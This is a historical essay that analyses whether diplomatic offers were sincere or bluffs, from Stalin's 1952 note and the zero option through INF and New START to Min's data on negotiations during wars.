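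According to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*, the Western powers rejected the note as a ruse to undermine their planned defence pact. Steininger thinks they later changed their minds, but Molotov's papers suggest that their original suspicion was largely right. His officials expected the West to refuse and planned how to benefit from it, and one of them, Gribanov, also planned how to avoid an acceptance. Stalin's own intentions are less certain, because he gave many instructions orally and about 200 files from his collection, many of them important, were still secret when Ruggenthaler wrote. Steininger's claim that the West lost a chance to learn what Stalin wanted is much easier to defend than Loth's claim that it lost a chance to reunify Germany.

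### Vietnam and the question of equal footing

The Americans offered a mutual withdrawal of their own in October 1966, when they had more than 300,000 troops in South Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson met the leaders of South Vietnam and five other allies in Manila, and on 25 October they promised to remove the allied forces within six months after North Vietnam pulled its troops back, stopped sending more and allowed the violence to subside. The North therefore had to move first, and Washington would judge whether the violence had fallen far enough.

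Johnson issued this "Manila formula" two weeks before congressional elections, so his opponents had reason to suspect a campaign gesture. Richard Nixon, then a private citizen campaigning for Republicans, warned that mutual withdrawal would hand victory to the communists if the North kept supplying the guerrillas in the South. If Nixon was right, Hanoi had a reason to accept, so the formula was a poor choice for anyone who wanted to be sure of a refusal.

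As president, Nixon offered easier terms on 14 May 1969. Most of the American, allied and North Vietnamese troops would leave South Vietnam together, in agreed stages over twelve months. The rest would then move into fixed areas and stay there without fighting until they went home. An international body would supervise the withdrawals and, later, elections.

Hanoi had never publicly admitted that its army was in the South, so it could hardly promise to withdraw it. To get around this, Nixon said the United States would no longer argue over whether the troops were there, as long as they left and there were reliable assurances that they would not return. If he had hoped for a refusal, he would have had no reason to remove this obstacle.

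But Hanoi objected mainly to treating the two armies as equals. It regarded Vietnam as one country, which the 1954 Geneva agreements had divided only temporarily. In its view, Vietnamese soldiers were defending their homeland against American invaders, so a plan that treated both as outside forces equated the aggressor with the victim. Six days before Nixon spoke, the communist front in the South had published a ten-point proposal that demanded an unconditional American withdrawal and said the Vietnamese parties would settle the question of Vietnamese forces among themselves.

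Geography made the plan unequal too. North Vietnamese troops could walk back across the border, while American troops would have had to cross the Pacific, probably against the wishes of Congress. Washington could cite this as a reason to insist on supervision. Hanoi could point out that its allies in the South would face a large army that the Americans had trained and equipped.

Nixon's private conduct suggests that he wanted Hanoi to accept his offer. On 15 July he wrote secretly to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, urging him to negotiate, while warning through intermediaries of harsher action if there was no progress by November. Ho replied in August, repeating that the Americans must get out. On 3 November Nixon read his own letter aloud on television, described Ho's reply as a flat rejection, and released the text of both to show that Hanoi was the obstacle. His public use of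 the letters after the approach failed does not prove that he had planned it in July.

Nixon's officials could also see that Hanoi had less and less reason to accept. In June he had announced that 25,000 American troops would leave without waiting for the North to withdraw. In September his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned him that withdrawals would become like "salted peanuts" to the public, with each one leading to demands for more. If Hanoi expected the Americans to leave anyway, it had no need to withdraw its own army in return.

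In secret talks in May 1971, Kissinger stopped insisting on a North Vietnamese withdrawal. The Paris agreement of January 1973 gave the Americans sixty days to leave and let well over 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers stay. Washington had wanted a mutual withdrawal, which would have suited it far better than this agreement. Its 1969 offer seems to have had little chance of success, and less as American troops went home.

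### Fifteen years of talks in Vienna

Talks on mutual troop withdrawal from Europe helped keep American troops there. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had argued since 1966 that the wealthy allies could defend themselves and that the United States should bring many of its soldiers home. In May 1971 he proposed a law to halve the American force of about 300,000 in Europe. The Nixon administration feared that it would pass.

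On 14 May the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave a speech in Tbilisi inviting the West to begin talks on cutting forces in Central Europe. He compared Western governments to people who judge a wine without tasting it. The administration could now tell senators that it would be foolish to withdraw troops unilaterally when Moscow might soon offer concessions in return. Five days later the Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 61 votes to 36.

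Brezhnev had thus helped to keep American soldiers in Germany. He may have been repeating his March proposal without thinking about the Senate. Or he may have preferred an orderly reduction to a sudden American exit, after which West Germany might have built a larger army.

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna in October 1973. They covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. NATO wanted each side to cut to 700,000 ground troops. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact wanted both sides to make similar cuts, which would have preserved its lead in troop numbers.

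In 1976 the Pact provided figures for its own forces, and two years later it accepted the ceiling of 700,000. By then the two sides were arguing about how many soldiers were already there.

| Ground troops in the area, 1976 | Number | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | About 790,000 | About 90,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own count | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's count | About 950,000 | About 250,000 |

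By the Pact's figures, the armies were already almost equal and would make almost equal cuts, but by NATO's figures, the Pact would have to remove almost three times as many soldiers as NATO. The West refused to sign until the two sides agreed on the starting numbers, because it could not check a reduction from an unknown total. Part of the gap may have come from different rules about whom to count as a soldier. To settle the difference, the Pact would have had to list its units and let outsiders verify them, and Moscow was no more willing to do that than it had been in the test-ban talks.

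Min's claim that both superpowers meant the talks to languish is plausible, but the length of the talks alone does not prove it. The side benefits for Washington included an argument it could keep using against Mansfield and allied governments that wanted smaller armies. Moscow gained a say in discussions about the size of the West German army. Both could keep these benefits without accepting a bad treaty, and whichever walked out would have taken the blame.

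Both sides nevertheless made concessions that are hard to explain if they wanted only delay. In 1975 NATO offered to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads as part of a trade for the withdrawal of a Soviet tank army. In December 1985 it stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop figures before the first cuts, and proposed that 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops leave under a system of inspections. The Pact found the inspections excessive. The talks ended without a treaty in February 1989, two months after Mikhail Gorbachev had promised to remove far more troops than the 1985 proposal covered, without asking for anything in return.

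### Gorbachev goes first

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband. Altogether, 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks would leave those three countries. Across Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, Soviet forces would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

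Gorbachev did not demand matching cuts in 1988. Stalin, Johnson and Nixon had all proposed withdrawals that would happen only if the other side accepted, so they gave up nothing if it refused. Gorbachev would give up the tanks whatever NATO did, which is why Kydd chose these cuts as a case for his model of reassurance. The choice of units also mattered, because Gorbachev promised to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing forces, which an army needs far more for an invasion than for defence.

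There were still reasons for doubt. About thirty Soviet divisions were stationed in Eastern Europe, so most would remain. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and Gorbachev needed to spend less on the army whether or not he wanted to reassure anyone. He also wanted the publicity, and while preparing the speech he told his aides that it should be the reverse of Churchill's 1946 Iron Curtain speech.

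The announcement surprised American intelligence. Douglas MacEachin, who led Soviet analysis at the CIA, told a Senate committee that day that people would have thought his office was crazy if it had predicted such a cut a week earlier. In January 1989 the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that Gorbachev might be using a peace offensive to make trouble within the Western alliance. President George H. W. Bush ordered a policy review before responding.

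In an American intelligence estimate that April, analysts disagreed about Gorbachev's motives. Some thought he was making tactical changes to win a breathing space for the economy, after which the old competition could resume. Others thought he had fundamentally rethought what the Soviet Union needed for its security. The planned withdrawal of six divisions he had announced in his speech was consistent with either view.

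The first tanks left Hungary that month, in front of Western journalists. In May Bush proposed limiting the United States and the Soviet Union to 275,000 troops each in Europe outside their own territory, which would have required much larger Soviet cuts than American ones. By September American intelligence had concluded that the Warsaw Pact would need considerably longer to prepare an attack than estimated in 1984, which would give NATO more warning. Analysts could reach that judgement by counting the forces that had left and those due to leave, without first agreeing on what Gorbachev intended.

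## Missile and testing offers, 1981–2026

President Ronald Reagan offered Moscow the "zero option" in November 1981. Several of the officials behind the offer expected Moscow to refuse it, but Gorbachev signed a treaty based on it a year before he announced his troop cuts.

### Zero for zero

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach every capital in Western Europe. In response, NATO decided in December 1979 that it would station 572 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and that Washington would try to negotiate limits with Moscow in the meantime.

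Reagan inherited both parts of this plan. Large crowds were marching against the missiles, and some of the governments that had agreed to host the missiles were wavering. Time reported that by mid-1981 his officials had concluded that the allies would block the deployment unless the administration at least appeared to be negotiating seriously.

The idea of trading all of one side's missiles for all of the other's came from Europe. Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to a peace campaigner that Washington had copied it from the marchers' banners. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who distrusted arms control, adopted the idea and widened it to cover every Soviet SS-20, including those in Asia, because crews could drive those back within range of Europe. Burt and Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, preferred to let Moscow keep a smaller SS-20 force while NATO deployed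 enough missiles to match its warheads. Haig objected that an agreement on zero missiles could not be negotiated. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, he feared people would suspect Washington of using the talks as cover for a nuclear build-up.

Perle won the argument. In *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, a speech broadcast live to Western Europe on 18 November, Reagan (1981) offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types.

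### Who wanted a refusal

Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, had argued for the zero option before the National Security Council on 13 October. He said the Soviets "will certainly reject" it and would be "set back on their heels" either way. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, quotes the exchange in its chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*.

An unsigned memorandum in *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1981), which the national security adviser, Richard Allen, circulated before a White House meeting on 5 November, argued that a long stalemate would help the deployment most, provided that it came from a Soviet refusal of a popular American proposal. It treated a small success as a greater danger, because if Moscow offered to cut its 250 SS-20s to 150, the allies might give up their own missiles and leave NATO with none.

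Five days later the head of the CIA's arms control staff described a general consensus that no conceivable agreement was both negotiable and in the American interest. According to the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), the political aims therefore came first: to keep allied governments behind the deployment and to persuade the public that Soviet stubbornness was preventing agreement. Thomas Graham, then an arms control official, later called the zero option "a formula for stalemate". Douglas MacEachin of the CIA said he knew at first hand that some of its designers had meant it to fail. Reagan's formal directive gave his negotiators no fallback position.

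The same papers also contain evidence that the offer was sincere. In his memorandum, Allen called zero "the right position to take". He argued that Moscow would give up missiles only if it truly feared the American ones, so Washington must be ready to stand by the offer "for as long as it takes". The CIA memorandum favoured a version that would leave the United States better off militarily if Moscow accepted. The Pentagon wanted to add a shorter-range Soviet missile to the list, but the memorandum advised against this because neither allies nor critics would take such a proposal seriously. Reagan left that missile out.

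Perle's own position is unclear. Wittner thinks Perle saw no drawback in making an offer that Moscow could not accept. But the CIA memorandum reports that Perle doubted the allies would ever take the American missiles and thought the programme made little military sense. If so, Soviet acceptance would have eliminated the SS-20s in exchange for weapons he never expected to be deployed. Weinberger had more to lose from Soviet acceptance, and Perle recalled that his boss was slow to support zero because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it".

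If the Soviets had accepted, Reagan would have had to decide what to do. In January 1982 he wrote in his diary that he had told his negotiators he did not want a single nuclear missile left in Europe, and that if anyone walked out of the talks, it had to be the Soviets. He seems to have wanted the missiles gone and to have wanted Moscow to take the blame if they stayed. He probably saw the zero option as an offer that was unlikely to succeed but worth trying. Some of his officials meant it to be refused, and the risk of acceptance looked small to them, since Weinberger put the chance far below the 2/7 at which the bluff in the earlier example stopped being worthwhile.

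### A walk in the woods

Nitze thought zero was a good opening position but did not expect to end there. In July 1982 he took his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, for a walk in the hills near Geneva and showed him papers that assumed Moscow would never accept zero. Under the compromise they worked out, the Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s sharply, and NATO would deploy cruise missiles but give up the Pershing II.

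Nitze had cleared none of this with Washington. Richard Boverie, the arms control director on the National Security Council staff, warned that Nitze might have undercut the zero option by showing interest in something less. Perle and Weinberger fought the compromise, and Reagan decided he could not give up the Pershing II. Moscow also rejected it, probably because it thought holding out could keep American missiles out of Europe altogether, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*.

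Reagan's rejection of a deal that left some SS-20s in place does not show that he was bluffing, because a president who sincerely wanted zero might also have rejected it. But in March 1983, with allied governments urging him to be more flexible, he offered to accept equal numbers of warheads above zero. That offer also failed. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the Pershing II, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

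### Brezhnev's freeze

On 16 March 1982 Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would deploy no more medium-range missiles in its European territory until the two sides reached an agreement or the United States began practical preparations to deploy its own. NATO had not yet deployed any of its 572 planned missiles, so a freeze on both sides would have kept the Soviet SS-20s in place and left the West with nothing comparable. Washington turned down the offer.

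The Soviet force kept growing. In November 1981 the CIA counted 252 SS-20 launchers, with another 81 to come at bases under construction. Two years later Nitze put the number of SS-20s at 360. The increase does not prove that Brezhnev broke his word, because it includes missiles in Asia, which the freeze did not cover, and missiles deployed in the months before he announced it. American officials said that work was also continuing on bases in the European part of the Soviet Union. In May 1982 Brezhnev added that the freeze covered the construction of launch sites, which suggests that his first announcement had not ruled it out.

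Under the freeze, Moscow would have finished the bases it had already started and given up only what it might have built next. Even a government with no interest in a lasting limit could have offered that, so the offer was almost no evidence that Moscow wanted one. It may still have been sincere, because its terms would have stopped NATO at zero while Moscow kept what it had, and Moscow had good reason to want that.

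### Eighteen months without a test

Gorbachev gave up more in his first large offer. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and would continue the halt if the United States joined it. The United States declined. In January 1986 he extended the halt for three months anyway, as The Press reported in *N-weapons gone by 2000?* (1986).

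After an American test in Nevada that April, Moscow said it would resume testing. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told reporters the halt had set back Soviet military power to some extent, but that the political gains "were greater than the purely military setback we suffered". Gorbachev then renewed the halt, and the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987.

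In 1958 Moscow had resumed testing within six months because the Americans would not stop. This time it held off for a year and a half while they continued. A government interested only in publicity would have found that harder to justify to its generals. Gorbachev said the decision had not been easy for the Politburo because it interrupted a programme of tests. Akhromeyev's remark confirms that the pause had a military disadvantage, though he also thought the publicity had outweighed it.

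Nogee, who had described the "joker" in the disarmament talks of the 1950s, pointed out in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy* (1987) that Moscow would have gained if the United States had accepted its offer. A test ban would have stopped work on the X-ray laser, one of the technologies for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. This gave Gorbachev a self-interested reason to make the offer, but it is also a reason to think he wanted the United States to accept.

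### A plan to abolish nuclear weapons

On 15 January 1986, in the same statement that extended the test halt, Gorbachev proposed to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000. The superpowers would first halve their long-range arsenals and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. Other nuclear states would join from 1990, and from 1995 all would destroy their remaining weapons. The plan also banned weapons in space, which would have ended SDI.

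In the spring of 1985, Akhromeyev had a few Soviet military officers start work on the plan in secret. They presented it only after Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva that November and found that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report two insiders' later accounts of the drafters' motives. Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman, wrote that they thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, but expected the offer to strengthen the Soviet bargaining position and provide some good propaganda. General Viktor Starodubov recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet side could "make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons".

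The officers therefore expected a refusal, but they may not have needed one. According to Starodubov, Akhromeyev would have been content with either answer, because without nuclear weapons NATO would have faced the larger Soviet army with conventional forces alone. So the offer looks more like a long shot with attractive side effects than one made to be refused. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, counts Akhromeyev among the real supporters of arms reductions. Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide who had admired the plan in his diary that January, later decided it had been mainly propaganda by the military.

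All of this comes from later recollections. Starodubov titled his 2007 memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*, so he had a reason to insist that the generals never meant to give so much away. The General Staff's archives are still closed.

Gorbachev had a different purpose from the drafters. He thought Reagan might like the plan, and Grachev says Gorbachev "trapped" his generals into supporting deep cuts by adopting a text they had written.

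In Washington, Kenneth Adelman, the arms control director, called the plan "largely propaganda", and Weinberger thought it was meant to kill SDI. Reagan disagreed. After a meeting on 3 February he wrote in his diary that some of his advisers had wanted to call it a publicity stunt, but he preferred to share the goal and ask for details, because "if it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them". Gorbachev made the same argument for accepting in detail in April, when he asked visiting congressmen why nobody would "catch Gorbachev at his word". The National Security Archive (2016) prints both remarks.

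Neither man got the test he asked for. Every major allied leader except the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, opposed abolition, and the State Department and the Pentagon argued over how to reply. In his letter of 22 February, Reagan addressed only the medium-range missiles.

Nogee suggested two ways to tell a serious offer from propaganda. He asked whether the offer was realistic, and gave abolishing nuclear weapons as an example of an unrealistic one. He also doubted offers made when tension was high. These tests are sensible guides to what two governments are likely to sign soon, but they reveal little about what a proposer wants. The zero option would have failed both tests in 1981.

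### Moscow accepts

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev agreed to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe and dropped his demand for compensation for British and French weapons, on the condition that Reagan limit SDI. Reagan refused. Perle told WGBH, an American broadcaster, that the missile concessions had been a lure.

If the missile offer was a lure to win limits on SDI, Gorbachev soon stopped using it that way. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev needed a separate missile treaty quickly if he hoped to sign a larger one on long-range weapons before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed on 26 February, and two days later Gorbachev announced that he would no longer tie the missiles to SDI.

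Gorbachev's reasons for eventually accepting zero matter for judging the 1981 offer. He told The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying the SS-20 had been a mistake because it let the United States place the Pershing II within five minutes' flight of Moscow, "like holding a gun to our head". American specialists said the missile could not reach Moscow, but Soviet leaders did not believe them. This supports Allen's memorandum, which predicted that only fear of the American missiles would make Moscow trade. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner credits the peace movement and quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo that separating the issues would be "our response to the state of public opinion". Savranskaya and Blanton add that Soviet scientists had persuaded him that SDI would not work. He could have had all these reasons at once. If the Americans who backed zero in 1981 expected deployment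 to lead eventually to Soviet agreement, their offer was patient and not a bluff. Whoever wrote Allen's memorandum may have expected this, but Graham and MacEachin describe colleagues who did not.

In April Gorbachev made another concession, agreeing to include the Oka, a new Soviet missile whose tested range of 400 kilometres was below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Akhromeyev opposed this, and Gorbachev invited him to the meeting with the American secretary of state, George Shultz, only after the two men had finished discussing the missile. The defence minister called the concession a "state crime". By July Gorbachev had also given up the missiles in Asia.

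### Caught by their own offer

American and allied officials who had counted on a Soviet refusal were now in trouble. In *The Danger of Arms Control*, a spring 1987 Spectator article, Evans-Pritchard called the zero option a "wrecking proposal" that had come back like a boomerang. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's outgoing commander, said the alliance would be "mad" to accept it. Midge Decter, a conservative campaigner, said of Perle's idea that "frankly it was overly bright". Perle himself cautiously welcomed the Soviet move.

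According to *Weinberger note of meeting with MT*, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was "absolutely delighted" with the zero option in December 1981. In her memoirs, she wrote that she had always disliked it and went along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". Weinberger therefore could not tell from her approval whether she wanted the missiles gone.

There was another reversal over inspection. American governments had complained for forty years that Moscow would not let inspectors in. In March 1987 the Soviet side proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than Washington was then willing to accept. Perle complained that the United States had to lower its verification standards to get the Asian missiles included.

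Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, and inspections continued for another ten years.

Shultz wrote that Washington could not have backed out because, after it had held to zero throughout the years of protest, a reversal would have been "political dynamite". An offer can therefore bind the government that makes it, whatever its officials privately hoped. But in 1955 the United States withdrew its terms on troop numbers after Moscow had moved towards them, and suffered little for it. Those terms were technical and came from a United Nations subcommittee, while zero was simple enough to fit on a banner, and allied leaders had defended it to their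 voters for six years. Voters may seldom punish a broken promise of restraint, but those who had put up with new missiles on the understanding that Moscow was to blame would have had an obvious grievance.

Reagan also wanted the treaty. He had said in January 1984 that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms", against the advice of officials who thought the idea too radical. If the president had shared Weinberger's fears, Washington might have found a reason to object to the inspections or to some missile the treaty left out, and the public commitment might not have been enough to secure the treaty.

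### A moratorium on missiles already in place

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The United States had complained publicly since 2014 that Russia was violating it, and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. The dispute was over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Moscow said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

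President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned kind in any region until American ones appeared there. In September 2019 he wrote to NATO members and other governments to propose that both sides make the same promise. NATO answered that the offer was not credible, because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. If NATO was right, the offer resembled Brezhnev's freeze, because Russian missiles were already in place and American ones had yet to be deployed. Russia maintained that neither side had any such missiles, which would make the offer even-handed. President Emmanuel Macron of France did not accept the moratorium, but thought the allies should discuss it with Moscow.

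In October 2020 Putin made a more specific offer, to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO stationed no comparable missiles in Europe. He also suggested that NATO inspect Russian bases in Kaliningrad, on the Baltic coast, and that Russia inspect the launchers in Romania and a similar site in Poland. The offer addressed part of NATO's objection and gave its governments something to test. It had the weakness that Perle saw in a Europe-only deal in 1981, because crews could drive the missiles back. Inspecting Kaliningrad would also have revealed nothing about bases elsewhere in Russia. NATO could have asked to inspect the places where it believed the missiles were, but it did not take up the offer.

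After the treaty ended, both countries moved towards the weapons it had banned. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the prohibited range within three weeks. In 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines and announced plans to station some in Germany. That November, Russia fired a new medium-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry declared that Russia no longer felt bound by its moratorium, blaming the American deployments. Russia must have started developing the Oreshnik well before it ended the moratorium, but Putin had promised only to hold back deployment, a limit the Americans quickly noticed in 2019.

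### One more year of New START

By then one treaty still limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, ending the exchange of data, but said it would stay within the limits.

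The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the balance. The offer required Russia only to carry on as before, and it did not restore inspections. The United States could still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. Putin still had good reason to want the United States to accept, because without the limits it could have loaded spare warheads onto missiles it already had.

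President Donald Trump told reporters in October that Putin's offer sounded like a good idea. His government never formally answered it, and in January 2026 he said that if the treaty expired, it expired. On the day it did, he rejected an extension and called for a new and better agreement. The Russian Foreign Ministry had already complained that Washington was ignoring the offer and said that neither country was bound any longer. A week later Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did.

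Washington could have tested Putin's offer at little risk by accepting it on condition that inspections or data exchanges resumed. A Russian refusal would have been only weak evidence of bad faith, since Moscow might have feared for the security of its bases during the war in Ukraine. But if Russia had accepted, each side could have checked the other's warheads for the first time in six years. By not answering, the United States learned nothing more about what Putin wanted and let Moscow present the silence as a refusal.

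## What counts across many negotiations show

Stalin's note and the zero option are famous partly because they were unusual, so they may be poor guides to ordinary offers. Some political scientists have instead scored many negotiations or diplomatic acts by the same rules and looked for patterns.

### Scoring concessions

Jensen's *Soviet-American Bargaining Behavior in the Postwar Disarmament Negotiations* (1963) was an early study of this kind, covering the talks that Nogee described. To score concessions, a researcher can compare each new proposal with the one before it, counting a move towards the other side as a concession and a move away as a retraction. The dispute over troop ceilings in the 1950s is a short example.

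| Date | Move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 1955 | Moscow accepts almost exactly the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million | Soviet concession |
| 1956 | Washington rejects those figures and proposes 2.5 million | American retraction |
| 1957 | Moscow accepts 2.5 million as a first stage | Soviet concession |

By this score, Washington backed away as Moscow moved closer to agreement, which matches what Evangelista found in the American documents. But the first row leaves out the Soviet condition that foreign bases must close. A researcher who included it would have to decide how many soldiers the bases were worth, and might conclude that Moscow had conceded nothing.

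Retractions can also have innocent causes. In early 1959, mistaken test data led the United States to demand more inspections, which a score would record as drawing back. A run of concessions does not prove sincerity either, as Nogee's account of the joker showed.

Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) examines the related question of whether the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated one another's cooperative acts. Osgood's GRIT depends on such reciprocation. Yet reciprocation is weak evidence of a government's aims, since in Kydd's model even an unwilling government will match a step that requires little sacrifice. A failure to reciprocate is just as ambiguous. During Gorbachev's test halt, a count of cooperative acts would have been the same whether Washington suspected a trick or simply wanted to keep testing.

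### Two centuries of talks during wars

Eric Min's research deals with sincerity more directly. For *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, a chapter of *Words of War*, he used more than 350 sources to identify the days when the two sides negotiated in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They negotiated on 6,332 of 36,834 days, or 17%, which Min divides into 189 rounds of talks with a median length of nine days.

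Min counts a round of negotiations only if official representatives of both sides made or considered offers about ending the fighting. He treats a series of weekly meetings as one round if each meeting ended with an agreement to hold the next. The parties did not have to be negotiating in good faith, and Min does not try to judge whether they were, because he thinks such data cannot reveal what belligerents truly intended.

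Instead, he records who wanted the talks. He calls a round internal if the belligerents sought it themselves, and external if it resulted mainly from outside pressure. A government at war usually hesitates to ask for talks because the enemy may read the request as weakness and fight harder. One that asks anyway probably wants a settlement. Outside pressure reduces the risk of looking weak, so a government may attend only for the side effects.

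Deciding who wanted the talks takes some care. President Theodore Roosevelt won the Nobel Peace Prize after the 1905 conference that ended the war between Russia and Japan, but Min codes the round as internal because Japanese officials had quietly asked Roosevelt to step in. He codes talks between three Central American states in July 1906 as external because the United States and Mexico had pressed for them, even though the talks ended the war within a day. Because he classifies rounds by origin rather than outcome, he can check whether the two kinds turned out differently.

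| Who wanted the talks | Rounds | Rounds that ended the war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belligerents (internal) | 113 | 38 | 34% |
| Outsiders (external) | 76 | 11 | 14% |
| All | 189 | 49 | 26% |

Internal talks were more than twice as likely as external ones to end the war, as Min's theory predicts. Timing may account for part of the difference. External talks were more common in the first half of a war and internal ones in the second, when both sides knew more about how the fighting was likely to go. Early talks might therefore fail more often even if everyone involved wanted peace. Outsiders may also press hardest for talks in the wars that are hardest to settle.

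In an earlier article, *Talking While Fighting* (2020), Min found that belligerents negotiated more often in wars since 1945, but that their talks were much less likely to signal the end of the war. He attributes this to stronger international pressure for peace, especially from nuclear weapons and alliances. This pattern would appear if the talks were insincere, but also if sincere governments found it easier to start talking and so tried earlier and more often. The Korean War had three rounds of talks, all internal, of which the first two failed and the third produced the armistice.

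### What the fighting reveals

In *A Theory of Wartime Negotiations*, Min also expects talks to be more sincere after one side has won a clear run of battles. If two armies each win two of four battles, both can still believe they will win the war, so either may see talks as a chance to bring up more troops. If one army wins all four, the other has much less reason to think that time will help it.

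He gives the example of the war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire in 1877. On 9 December the Russians took the fortress town of Plevna and captured 43,000 soldiers. Three days later the Ottoman government asked the European powers to help arrange a peace. It was so worried about looking weak that it soon sent a second note denying that it was approaching the powers "as a vanquished State". By the end of January the Russians had reached Constantinople, and the Ottomans accepted harsh terms.

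*Time to Stop Talking*, the book's conclusion, reports that a clear trend on the battlefield predicts negotiations much better than a stalemate does. This counts against a leading theory in conflict resolution research, that the time for talks comes when both sides are suffering in a deadlock. Outside pressure weakens the pattern, because governments then negotiate whether or not the fighting has shown who is likely to win. According to Min, talks are most likely to be insincere when outsiders are pushing for them and neither side is clearly winning.

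These are statements about likelihood, so a government that receives an offer during a stalemate cannot infer from them that the offer is insincere. Poland and Soviet Russia met in July 1919, before either had won decisively, and Min himself considers those talks sincere.

### Why no base rate follows

If we knew what share of past offers were insincere, we could use that share as a first estimate, or base rate, for a new offer. We can't get it by counting the 140 rounds, out of 189, that did not end a war. Those 189 rounds took place in 92 wars, and each war could end only once, so at least 97 rounds had to fail however badly the parties wanted peace.

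The data also cannot show how many of the failures were insincere. If, as Min assumes, any talks that end a war are sincere, the share of insincere rounds depends on how often sincere ones succeed.

| If this share of sincere rounds ended the war | then this share of all rounds was insincere |
|---|---|
| 26% | 0% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 100% | 74% |

All three rows fit the observed success rate of 26%. To choose between them, we would have to know how often sincere talks fail, which we cannot learn from these data because a sincere offer that fails looks the same as a bluff.

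The data support a comparison a little better. If sincere rounds were equally likely to succeed whoever had wanted them, external rounds were less than half as likely to be sincere as internal ones. For example, all internal rounds and 43% of external rounds could have been sincere, or 50% and 22%. But that assumption is probably wrong, because internal and external rounds were spread so differently over the course of a war.

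An agreement also probably doesn't prove that everyone was sincere. The zero option became a treaty even though some of the officials behind it had hoped for a refusal. So even the rounds that succeeded are an uncertain guide to what the parties first wanted.

Min's data may be missing some negotiations. The last secret round it includes took place in 1965, when a former American ambassador met a North Vietnamese representative. Min acknowledges that later ones may still be classified. Secret talks cannot impress an audience, so they may be sincere more often than public ones, and leaving them out would then make recent diplomacy look less sincere than it was.

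The data cannot be used to rank governments by honesty, because the sources rarely make clear which belligerent first asked to talk. Several Americans who had negotiated with communist governments wrote books about how the other side wasted time, among them *How Communists Negotiate* by Admiral C. Turner Joy, who led the United Nations delegation in Korea. But Min argues that governments of every political and cultural background use talks to advance their own interests. His argument is a reason to judge American and Soviet offers by the same standard, though it does not show that the two governments bluffed equally often.

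### From ceasefires to arms control

Min's distinction between internal and external talks works because a government at war takes a risk when it asks to negotiate. A government that proposes a halt to an arms race in peacetime usually risks less, and may win praise at home and abroad. Khrushchev's test halt of March 1958 and Reagan's zero option both came without a mediator's prompting, and there were good reasons to doubt both. An unprompted offer in arms control is therefore much weaker evidence that a government wants a deal.

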